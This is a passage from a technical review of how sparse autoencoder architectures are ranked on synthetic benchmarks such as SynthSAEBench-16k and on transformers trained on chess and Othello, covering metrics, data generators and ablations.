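An SAE can have enough latents and still mix features if too few latents can fire at once. Suppose that two features with perpendicular directions each occur alone on 20% of inputs and together on 5%, and that a TopK SAE has two latents but $k = 1$. When both features occur, one latent has to reconstruct both. That latent fires on one feature alone on 20% of inputs and on both together on 5%, as in the hedging example, and the same 13-degree tilt lowers the error from 0.050 to 0.038. With $k = 2$, the true directions reconstruct every input, so tilting can't lower the error. *Sparse but Wrong (2025)* argues more generally that an incorrect L0 leads an SAE to learn incorrect features.

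A TopK SAE can activate the right number of latents on average and still activate the wrong number on individual inputs. If some inputs contain two features and others ten, a TopK SAE with $k = 6$ activates too many latents for the former and too few for the latter. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs can vary the number of active latents per input, so synthetic data with a varying number of features favours them. They lose this advantage when every input has exactly three active features, as in the data of O'Neill and colleagues.

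The evidence from language models on this point is more modest. On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues varied L0 from about 5 to 200 and found that a very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but the effect was minor compared with that of width. In the absorption study, Gemma Scope latents matched first letters best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The study cautions against inferring an optimal L0 from these figures, since the results also varied by letter.

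The correct L0 is known only on the testbed. There, a researcher can set $k$ to the true number of active features and show a TopK or BatchTopK SAE at its best. On a language model, the researcher has to guess $k$, and an architecture that is less sensitive to a wrong L0 may outperform TopK and BatchTopK.

### Opposite toys, opposite orders

Changing one probability in a toy dataset can reverse the ranking of two SAEs. One example is a dataset with a parent feature and a child feature, on which each SAE has two latents. If the child never occurs without the parent, the plain SAE shows absorption and the Matryoshka SAE has the better parent latent. If the child occurs alone fairly often, so that the two features are only correlated, the plain SAE recovers both, as it did in the hedging experiments. A Matryoshka SAE whose first prefix holds one latent can still lower its training loss by mixing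 them. Both datasets have sparse, linear, perpendicular features, and neither is obviously a less realistic model of the features in a language model.

Designers can also choose which difficulty to include. The tree of features contains the problem that Matryoshka SAEs solve, and it gives the SAE as many latents as features, so hedging does not appear in the full SAE. The clusters of unequal dimension penalise TopK but not SpaDE. These choices are legitimate because a toy model is meant to isolate one mechanism, and researchers have found both absorption and hedging in language-model SAEs. But an overall ranking depends on how common and how severe each problem is in the model under study. Hierarchy and correlation surely both occur in language models, and nobody has measured their proportions well enough to say which toy model should get more weight.

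## A large synthetic benchmark with known features

Each toy dataset in the previous section contains one or two difficulties, so its rankings reflect only those. SynthSAEBench-16k combines hierarchy, correlation and superposition in a dataset of 16,384 features, so a score on it reflects all three. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fixed the benchmark's settings so that researchers can compare scores across papers, and they also published software for building variants.

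### How the generator builds an activation

Each feature $i$ has a unit-length direction $d_i$ in a 768-dimensional space. The generator starts from random directions and pushes them apart with 100 steps of gradient descent, but with 21 features per dimension, some overlap is unavoidable. On average, a feature's absolute cosine similarity to its closest neighbour is about 0.15.

Each feature also has a firing probability $p_i$. The probabilities follow a Zipfian curve, like the frequencies of words in a language, and fall from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. To produce one activation, the generator goes through five steps:

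1. It draws one Gaussian number per feature, $g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$. The matrix $\Sigma = FF^\top + \text{diag}(\delta)$ correlates these numbers. $F$ has only 25 columns, which keeps sampling fast, and $\delta$ brings each variance up to 1.
2. It switches on every feature whose number exceeds a threshold, $z_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)]$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The threshold is 0.25 for a feature with $p_i = 0.4$ and 3.29 for one with $p_i = 0.0005$.
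3. It draws a strength for each active feature, $c_i = z_i \cdot \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i)$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard Gaussian noise. The means $\mu_i$ fall from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest, and most of the standard deviations $\sigma_i$ are below 1.
4. It changes some strengths to enforce a hierarchy.
5. It adds everything up, $a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$, where $b$ is a small constant vector.

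The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The trees hold 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 belong to no tree. A feature whose parent is inactive gets a strength of zero. Siblings can't be active together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird, so if several would fire, the generator keeps one at random. It then multiplies that child's strength by the ratio of the parent's strength to the parent's mean. For example, if a parent with a mean of 5 fires at 6, a child drawn at 4.5 ends up at 5.4.

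These rules would make the deeper features much rarer than their $p_i$, so the generator raises their firing probabilities before applying the rules. For example, four siblings might each have a probability of 0.02 under a parent with 0.1, so each should fire on 20% of the parent's firings. To make up for the firings each feature loses to its siblings, the generator multiplies this by $1 + 3 \times 0.2$, which gives 32%. After the siblings compete, each fires on 19.7% of the parent's firings, close to the 20% target.

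On average, 34 features are active on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the mean length of the activations to 28 to match one layer of Pythia-160m, a small open language model.

Nearly all the strong dependence between features in these data comes from the hierarchy trees, because at the standard settings the Gaussian numbers of two features typically correlate at only about 0.05, positively or negatively. The layout in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* shows that the trees also contain all of the 4,096 most common features, which are the ones an SAE of the recommended width should learn. These features are the top three levels of every tree and 1,408 features from the bottom level.

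### Scoring directions and firing

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the SAE's learned directions $w_j$ with the true ones. An algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, and the score is the average over the matched pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} |w_j^\top d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. Suppose an SAE has two latents, the data have three features, and the absolute cosine similarities are:

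| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Latent 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Both latents are closest to A, but only one can be matched to it. Matching latent 1 to A leaves latent 2 with at most 0.30, for a total of 1.20. Matching latent 1 to B and latent 2 to A gives a total of 1.65, so the MCC is 0.825.

Latent F1 treats each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction is closest to its own. In the example, both latents would count as detectors of A, because this score does not require a one-to-one matching. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

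$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a feature is present on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 120, including 90 of those 100, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. The benchmark reports the mean over all latents. Any activation above zero counts as firing, so very weak activations when the feature is absent reduce precision as much as strong ones. This probably lowers the scores of ReLU SAEs, which have no threshold to remove weak activations.

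A third score, uniqueness, is the number of features that are the closest match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. In the example, it is one half.

MCC and F1 can disagree because MCC depends only on the decoder's directions, while F1 depends mostly on the encoder once the closest feature has been identified. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, MCC stayed high at a high L0, while F1 on most architectures peaked clearly at one L0 and fell above it.

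An SAE with 4,096 latents is also unlikely to reach an MCC of 1 by ordinary training. In the discussion of his follow-up post, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin describes training a decoder of that width on the true feature strengths, which is equivalent to giving it a perfect encoder. The decoder reached an MCC of about 0.87, probably because of hedging, since most features have no latent of their own.

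### Five architectures, different orders

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples each. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and used five random seeds per setting. They did not test gated or plain TopK SAEs, so the benchmark's published order has no place for either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list these mean scores at an L0 of 25, roughly the number of active features among the 4,096 most common:

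| Architecture | Latent F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
| ReLU | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka has the best latents by both F1 and MCC, although only ReLU reconstructs worse. Matching pursuit reconstructs best but has the lowest F1, so choosing by reconstruction here would select the SAE with the worst detectors. BatchTopK and JumpReLU score almost the same throughout, as expected, because they work nearly the same way after training. The F1 and MCC rankings agree fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.8. The explained variance ranking has a correlation of 0 with the MCC ranking and -0.3 with the F1 ranking. These correlations are rough because there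 are only five architectures. Korznikov and colleagues found an even wider gap between reconstruction and feature recovery on their own synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where three of four architectures explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

Matryoshka's reconstruction looks less poor given that the SAE has only 4,096 latents. About 9 of the 34 active features on a typical input are not among the 4,096 most common. Based on the published frequencies and strengths, these rarer features account for roughly a quarter of the variance. An SAE whose latents matched the common features exactly, in direction and strength, would therefore explain only about 76%, which is close to Matryoshka's 77.9%. Matching pursuit explains 83.5%, which an SAE can reach only by using its latents to approximate features they do not represent.

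The standard deviations of F1, MCC and explained variance across seeds are all below 0.005, so even the small MCC difference between BatchTopK and JumpReLU is probably real. This precision is the benchmark's main practical advantage over tests on language models, and Chanin later used the same kind of SAEs to check SAEBench's metrics. The small spread shows that the ranking is reproducible on this dataset, but every seed trains on the same set of features, so another dataset might give a different ranking.

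No SAE came close to matching supervised probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels to train a logistic regression for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974. A linear readout can therefore detect these features accurately, but SAEs, which train without labels, don't detect them as well. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because each one used the best of 499 firing thresholds, chosen on separate validation data, whereas an SAE latent counts as firing at any value above zero. That difference in scoring may explain some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974.

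### How stable the order is

Matryoshka's lead depends on L0. At an L0 of 25, its F1 is 0.15 higher than BatchTopK's. At an L0 of 20, the difference is only 0.04, with Matryoshka at 0.860, JumpReLU at 0.824 and BatchTopK at 0.818. BatchTopK has the best MCC at an L0 of 20, at 0.753 compared with 0.746 for Matryoshka.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that some architectures have a better F1 at the lower L0 because of absorption. An SAE with absorption needs fewer active latents than there are active features, so at an L0 of 25 the spare latents presumably fire on the wrong inputs. They also argue that a user can pick the L0 at which an SAE performs best, which suggests comparing each architecture at its better L0. In that comparison, Matryoshka's F1 is 0.055 higher than JumpReLU's and 0.061 higher than BatchTopK's. On a language model, however, the user would have to guess which L0 is best.

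At an L0 of 15, Matryoshka's scores drop further because many of its latents are dead or nearly so. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to training rather than the architecture. They found that these latents still fire occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive in their test. They had already reduced the problem with a new auxiliary loss, which improved Matryoshka's scores, especially at low L0. The usual auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct what the full SAE misses, but the first prefix, which contains only the first 128 latents, misses much more. The new loss therefore trains the dead latents in each group on the error of their own prefix.

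JumpReLU also needed adjustments, because about 200 of its 4,096 latents died with the settings Anthropic had recommended for language models. Raising the initial threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, starting with longer latent directions and adding TopK's auxiliary loss eliminated most of the dead latents. The ReLU SAEs had no auxiliary loss. The published ranking therefore compares architectures together with their training recipes, some of which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso refined on the same dataset.

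Refining one architecture can raise benchmark scores as much as switching to another. In his follow-up post, Chanin describes having Claude, Anthropic's language model, run experiments in a loop to improve scores on the benchmark. Within about two days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The resulting SAE was a modified Matryoshka. The changes included starting training with a higher $k$ and lowering it gradually, and having the encoder correct its first estimate over a few further steps, a method adapted from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. The 0.09 gain in F1 is larger than Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK when each has its better L0, but Chanin suspects that much of the gain comes from over-optimising for this one dataset. On language models, the new encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best, and at gentler settings he could not tell an improvement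 from noise.

The dataset may favour Matryoshka. The 4,096 most common features all belong to trees, and the nested losses address absorption in trees. The SAE's smallest prefix also has 128 latents, the same as the number of roots. The next prefixes, at 512 and 2,048, are not far from the 640 and 2,688 features in the top two and top three levels. Someone training a Matryoshka SAE on a language model has no such guide to choosing prefix sizes. The paper doesn't test how much the similarity between prefix sizes and tree levels helps.

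Its ablations do vary several other settings, mostly at an L0 of 25:

- **Deeper trees.** With 128 roots, two children per feature and six levels below the root, Matryoshka still had the best F1 and MCC, and matching pursuit still reconstructed best. The number of roots was again equal to the smallest prefix.
- **Rarer features.** Lowering all firing probabilities, and L0 in proportion (to 12.5 when the probabilities were halved), left the order broadly the same.
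- **Correlation.** Raising the correlation scale from 0 to 0.25 slightly lowered F1 and had mixed effects on MCC. Changing the number of columns in $F$ had almost no effect.
- **Variable strengths.** When the standard deviation of firing strengths rose from 0.5 towards 10, ReLU overtook every other architecture on MCC.

The correlation test probably covered weaker correlations than its range of settings suggests. The generator shrinks $F$ whenever a feature's shared variance would exceed 0.99. With 16,384 features and 25 columns, that limit takes effect at a scale of about 0.13, where the Gaussian numbers of two features typically correlate at about 0.08, and higher settings would not strengthen the correlations. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about strongly correlated features outside a hierarchy, where Matryoshka's tendency to hedge should hurt it most.

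ReLU's win on MCC is the clearest reversal within the benchmark, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know what causes it. F1 fell for all architectures in the same test, which is easier to explain because a weakly active feature is hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features. Part of the fall may also be an artefact of the generator, which sets negative feature strengths to zero. With a mean strength between 4 and 5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the draws are negative, and the paper still counts those features as firing even though they add nothing to the activation. The reversal on MCC still weakens the case for dismissing ReLU SAEs based on the main results, because nobody knows how widely true feature strengths vary in a language model.

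A different generator can also reverse the order of Matryoshka and BatchTopK. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses synthetic data with about 12,000 true directions and reports an MCC of 0.18 for BatchTopK and 0.11 for Matryoshka at one setting, and 0.05 and 0.03 at another. Both architectures recovered so little that the comparison is weak evidence, but it does show that Matryoshka's lead doesn't hold on all large synthetic datasets. SynthSAEBench-16k itself is already being used in modified form. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) switches off the scaling of children by their parents and trains some SAEs with all 16,384 latents, so its scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

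### Matching pursuit and superposition noise

Matching pursuit's low scores are surprising because its step-by-step encoder can avoid the amortisation gap of linear encoders, and its designers meant it for hierarchies. This benchmark has both superposition and hierarchy, yet matching pursuit's latents are the worst at detecting the known features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the cause by changing the amount of superposition. They kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which raised the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour from about 0.10 to 0.25. All SAEs had an L0 of 25. As superposition increased, explained variance fell for four of the architectures, as expected. For matching pursuit, explained variance rose while MCC and F1 fell.

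They conclude that matching pursuit overfits superposition noise, the accidental overlaps between directions. At each step, it searches all 4,096 latents for the one that best fits what remains of the input, and with so many candidates, some will fit by chance. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions captures about 2% of the squared length of a random vector, and in 256 dimensions nearly 6%. Over 25 steps, these gains substantially improve reconstruction, even if the chosen latents have nothing to do with the features present. The other architectures choose all their latents at once from a single linear readout, so they cannot keep searching the remainder.

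Training then makes the problem worse because the decoder learns from those accidental choices. A latent that often helps to fill in leftovers moves towards them and away from any single feature. The uniqueness score is consistent with this explanation. Only 83% of matching pursuit's latents correspond to distinct features at an L0 of 25, and 76% do at an L0 of 20.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest more broadly that expressive encoders overfit more easily, which would help to explain why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat. Chanin's later experiment supports a narrower version of this claim. The encoder that helped to raise F1 to 0.97 also refines its estimate in several steps, so it is more expressive than a linear one. It improved feature recovery when limited to three steps. With more steps, or with extra weights to learn, explained variance rose but the latents no longer tracked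 the true features well. The risk of overfitting seems to depend on how far an encoder can reduce the remaining error, and a small amount of correction may help.

Matching pursuit's result also depends on the kind of hierarchy in the data. The method was designed for sibling features whose directions overlap, as the directions for two breeds of dog might. In SynthSAEBench-16k, siblings' directions overlap no more than those of any other two features, so the benchmark lacks the geometry that should favour matching pursuit, while still including the noise that harms it.

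### Does failure here rule an architecture out?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a lower-bound argument that an architecture that fails on truly linear features has little hope of working on a language model. Because SAEs fall short even on this benchmark's linear features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the architectures and their training. This is their answer to the common excuse that SAEs perform poorly because language models may not represent features as directions. The probes support their conclusion by showing that a linear readout could do much better on the same activations.

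The argument requires the benchmark to be easier than a language model in every respect that affects the result, but its features may overlap more, which would make it harder in that respect. The average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is 0.15 in the benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that it would be below 0.1 in a space of 6,000 or more dimensions, even with ten trillion features. They estimate that a billion features would produce a similarity of roughly 0.15 in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2,000 dimensions, but nobody knows whether that model has a billion features. With a million, the similarity would be about 0.11, near the mild end of their superposition test.

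This matters most for matching pursuit, whose latents get worse as superposition rises. A poor score at 0.15 does not show that it would fail in a much wider model with less overlap, so the benchmark alone would be a weak reason to abandon the design. But Chanin had already found in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* that matching pursuit SAEs also detected concepts less well than other SAEs on language models.

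The lower-bound argument also lacks a score below which an SAE counts as a failure, and none of the architectures recovers the features perfectly. BatchTopK's F1 of 0.73 at an L0 of 25 looks poor beside Matryoshka's 0.88, but it rises to 0.82 at an L0 of 20. The argument works best against an architecture that does badly at every L0 and under every variation of the data, and is much less useful for ranking those that do reasonably well.

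Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlation, the degree of hierarchy or the level of superposition. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", phenomena in real networks that nobody has thought to simulate. They could take the length of the activations from a real model, but not most of the settings that determine how the architectures rank. Matryoshka's win therefore depends on a guess that common features nearly always belong to trees.

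Another limit is that some features may not be single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examined concepts such as years and days of the week, which form smooth, low-dimensional shapes in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs covered each shape with many latents, each responding to a small part, instead of representing it compactly. How they divided the shape depended on the architecture. TopK separated the days of the week by angle, while ReLU divided them with flat boundaries.

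MCC cannot show which of these divisions is better, because a curved feature has no single true direction to match. Latent F1 has a similar problem, since a latent that responds only to the 1980s would detect part of a feature precisely and miss the rest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would like to add curved features to their generator, but they acknowledge that scoring SAEs on them is hard. Until someone adds these features and finds a way to score SAEs on them, an architecture that handles them well will not score any higher for it on this benchmark.

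## Rankings on transformers trained on chess and Othello

A transformer trained on board game moves develops its own representation of the game, much as a language model does with text. Researchers therefore don't have to choose how its features correlate or overlap, as they would when designing a synthetic benchmark, but they can still determine the exact position of every piece by replaying the moves.

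Labels this reliable are hard to get for language. The post *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* gives the example of chemical elements. Anthropic had examined how many elements had a matching latent in its SAEs, but a search for the string "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal.

### Two networks that track the board

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning*, Karvonen and colleagues used two existing transformers, each with 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations. The Othello model was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and the chess model on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Both predict the next token in a transcript that lists the moves without showing the board. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without keeping track of the pieces.

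Linear probes, the supervised classifiers that also served as a comparison on SynthSAEBench, give more direct evidence. They identified the piece on each square with an F1 of 0.98 in chess and 0.99 in Othello. Early work on the Othello model needed a nonlinear probe to recover the board. Linear probes worked once researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "theirs", from the viewpoint of the player to move, instead of black and white. The same is true of the chess model, so Karvonen and colleagues took activations only at the token just before white's move, where "mine" always means white.

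The positions of the pieces are therefore known features, or close to it. The networks also represent other things that nobody has listed, and many of the SAEs' latents reflected surface properties such as the presence of a particular token. Even when the board can be read from a network, the network may not use it consistently. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a finding by Vafa and colleagues that an Othello model trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. The model trained on random games did not have this problem, but the chess model might, because it learned from human games.

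### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues call each yes-or-no fact about the board a board state property. Their main list covers whether a given kind of piece stands on a given square, which makes 768 properties in chess and 128 in Othello. For chess, they added a list of strategic properties. It covers whether the opponent threatens each of the 64 squares and whether the player can legally move to each one, along with twelve other properties, such as check, pins, forks and castling rights.

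Their first metric, coverage, measures how well the best single latent detects each property. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its highest value in the data. With $\phi_{i,t}$ for latent $i$ as an on/off detector at that threshold, and $G$ for the list of properties,

$$\text{Coverage} = \max_t \ \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \ \max_i \ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

They tried ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, and the best was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Unlike the latent F1 of SynthSAEBench, coverage averages over properties instead of latents, so latents that match no listed property don't lower it. Another difference is that the threshold removes weak false activations, which should help ReLU SAEs.

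The second metric, board reconstruction, measures whether the latents together are enough to rebuild the position:

1. On 1,000 games, label each latent with every property that it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. A latent can have several labels or none.
2. On another 1,000 games, predict that a property holds whenever at least one latent with that label is on.
3. Compute the F1 between the predicted and the actual pieces in each position, ignoring empty squares, and average over positions.

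An invented board with three squares and one kind of piece shows how far the two can diverge. The example uses 27 positions: nine with pieces on squares 1 and 2, nine on 1 and 3, and nine on 2 and 3. For simplicity, it uses the same positions for labelling and testing.

SAE X has one latent per layout. The latent for the layout with pieces on squares 1 and 2 fires on nine positions, always correctly, but each of those squares has a piece in 18 positions. As a classifier for either square, the latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. SAE Y has one latent per square. Each fires on all 18 positions with a piece on its square and on two of the nine without one, which gives a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95.

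| | Coverage | Labels per latent | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE X, one latent per layout | 0.67 | 2 | 1.00 |
| SAE Y, one latent per square | 0.95 | 0 | 0.00 |

Y has much better coverage than X, but its latents just miss the precision threshold, so they get no labels and the predicted board is always empty. The real SAEs behaved more like X. Their reconstruction scores were much higher than their coverage scores because many latents detected configurations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

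### How p-annealing works

Karvonen and colleagues designed p-annealing to reduce shrinkage without the extra computation of a gated SAE. The pressure that its penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i^{\,p}$, puts on an activation $f$ is proportional to the penalty's slope, $p f^{\,p-1}$:

| $p$ | Slope at $f = 0.25$ | Slope at $f = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

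At $p = 1$, the penalty pushes a strong activation and a weak one down equally hard. At $p = 0.2$, it pushes the weak one about nine times as hard, so latents that barely fire tend to switch off while the others keep most of their strength.

A low $p$ also makes the penalty non-convex, and in early experiments training that started with one could get stuck in a poor solution. The procedure therefore lowers $p$ gradually:

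1. For the first 10,000 of about 36,600 training steps, $p$ stays at 1, and the SAE trains with an ordinary L1 penalty.
2. From then on, $p$ falls linearly and reaches 0.2 at the end of training.
3. Each time $p$ changes, the procedure rescales $\lambda$ so that the total penalty on recent batches stays the same:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s \, \frac{\sum f_i^{\,p_s}}{\sum f_i^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

Suppose the recent activations were 4 and 0.25, and $p$ fell from 1 to 0.9 in one step. The sum would drop from 4.25 to 3.77, so $\lambda$ would rise by 13%. With a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than without annealing. For gated SAEs, the same changing penalty replaces the L1 term on the gate.

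### The order of the four methods

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs per game on activations after the sixth layer, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents and a range of penalties. They compared ReLU and gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing. They did not test TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU or Matryoshka SAEs, so their results cannot be used to check most of the SynthSAEBench ranking.

The paper's tables list only the best score any method reached, so the comparison between methods comes from scatterplots and a few sentences of text. In both games, ReLU SAEs with p-annealing consistently had better coverage than plain ReLU SAEs and about the same coverage as gated SAEs without p-annealing, which puts plain ReLU last of the three. The paper also reports that p-annealing improved board reconstruction over plain ReLU. The text does not rank gated SAEs with p-annealing.

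This order is less clear because one sentence describes p-annealed and gated SAEs as similar on older metrics, then reports "clear improvements" from p-annealing on the new ones. That could mean p-annealing beat gated SAEs, but the statement that their coverage was comparable suggests the improvement is over plain ReLU SAEs.

The rankings thus agree between chess and Othello, and seem to agree between coverage and board reconstruction, but they show little more than that plain ReLU SAEs perform poorly. A rank correlation would add nothing, because two of the methods are tied and the text does not rank another. The games are also a narrow test of whether a ranking carries over between networks, because both networks have the same size and architecture, and the researchers trained the SAEs on the same layer with the same settings.

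Gated SAEs and p-annealed ReLU SAEs tied on coverage, but in chess the gated SAEs scored higher on an older metric, loss recovered. This metric measures how well the network still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. It is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros. The gated SAE's extra computation would have been worthwhile for someone who wanted faithful reconstruction, but not for someone who judged by coverage. SAEBench also includes both methods.

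The study also measured shrinkage, the tendency of reconstructions to be too short, using a factor $\gamma$ that equals 1 when there is no shrinkage. Gated and p-annealed SAEs improved on plain ReLU to a similar extent, but shrinkage was much worse in Othello ($\gamma$ around 0.80) than in chess (around 0.98). Less shrinkage can't by itself explain the better coverage, because coverage compares each activation with the latent's own maximum, and shrinking all of a latent's activations by the same factor would leave it unchanged. P-annealing must also have changed which inputs the latents fire on.

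SAEs with 8,192 latents also beat those with 4,096 on coverage and reconstruction, although the older metrics showed no difference. Karvonen and colleagues see this as evidence that their metrics measure differences in quality that other metrics don't. Some of the gain in coverage may come simply from having more latents to choose from, since coverage uses only the best latent for each property.

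### Probes and untrained networks as baselines

Karvonen and colleagues compared the SAEs with linear probes and with SAEs trained on networks whose weights were still random. The best scores for piece positions were:

| Game and metric | SAE, untrained network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
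| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

SAEs on the untrained networks did very badly, so the scores depend on what the networks learned. SAEs also did worse than probes, as they did on SynthSAEBench. A separate table in the chess study gives lower best scores for the same piece positions, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and the paper does not explain the difference.

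The untrained chess network's low score depends on excluding pieces that are still on their starting squares. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so a token's position in the transcript is enough to guess much of the board. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 when these pieces counted and 0.01 when the researchers excluded them.

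Othello coverage may understate how good the SAEs are. Cao and colleagues, who reused the evaluation, note that it averages over 192 properties, 64 of which concern empty squares, but then masks the empty squares. This caps every SAE's score at 0.667. They kept the uncorrected scores so that readers could compare them with the 2024 scores. If the cap also applied in 2024, the best SAE's 0.52 would correspond to 0.78, much closer to the probe's score. The correction multiplies every SAE's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

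The strategic properties are a less reliable basis for comparison, because some of them score well even on an untrained network:

| Chess property | Probe F1, trained | SAE coverage, trained | SAE coverage, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
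| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Castling appears in the transcript as a distinct string of symbols, so an SAE can detect it without any information about the board. The score for giving check is probably due to how often check occurs. If a property holds in 35% of positions, a latent that is always on has a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.52. Properties like these contribute to the average but provide almost no evidence about which architecture better recovers what the network learned.

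Even probes detect forks and pins poorly, so the network may not represent them linearly, or at all. An SAE may therefore score low on these properties because the network lacks the corresponding features.

### Later comparisons with newer architectures

Bussmann and colleagues applied both metrics to the chess model and added TopK and Matryoshka to ReLU, p-annealed and gated SAEs. Matryoshka performed about as well as the others up to an L0 of 150 and slightly worse above it. They suggest that this is because 150 active latents is a lot for a network with 512 dimensions, and that the same L0 is far smaller relative to the dimensions of a model like Gemma-2-2B. The peak scores were fairly close across all the architectures and mostly fell within the range up to 150, so plain ReLU's disadvantage in the 2024 study may be small when each method uses its best L0.

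The lack of a difference is surprising because Matryoshka's absorption rate on Gemma-2-2B was about a tenth of BatchTopK's. Absorption affects the two chess metrics differently. Suppose a pawn stands on e4 in 100 positions, 30 of which also have a knight on f3, and a combined latent for the two pieces absorbs the pawn. The pawn's latent then fires on only the 70 positions without the knight. Its recall falls to 0.70 and its F1 from 1 to 0.82, which lowers coverage. Board reconstruction stays perfect because the combined latent is labeled with both pieces.

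A Matryoshka SAE should therefore have gained on coverage if absorption were a major reason for the low scores. Absorption may be uncommon among piece positions, or hedging may have cancelled the benefit of reducing it. The chess experiment did not measure absorption separately, so its results can't distinguish these explanations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the language-model evidence for reduced absorption comes from tests of the first letters of words, which may have little in common with chess positions. The experiment also did not include a plain BatchTopK SAE, the closest comparison for the Matryoshka version. Bussmann and colleagues treated language models as the more relevant test and put the chess results in an appendix.

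Cao and colleagues made the broadest comparison, on the same Othello model and at the same layer as the 2024 study. They tested eight SAEs: ReLU and gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing, TopK, BatchTopK, SpaDE and a variant of SpaDE that uses cosine similarity. Five of the eight came from the collection that Karvonen and colleagues released, which contained more methods than the four in their paper. Neither this comparison nor the one on chess included JumpReLU or matching pursuit.

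With default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, too widely for any ranking to be meaningful. Cao and colleagues therefore selected the best configuration of each architecture by its average score on coverage, reconstruction, loss recovered and explained variance. The mean L0 of these eight configurations was 219, and for each architecture they chose the available SAE closest to that mean. Their L0 values ranged from 184 to 260.

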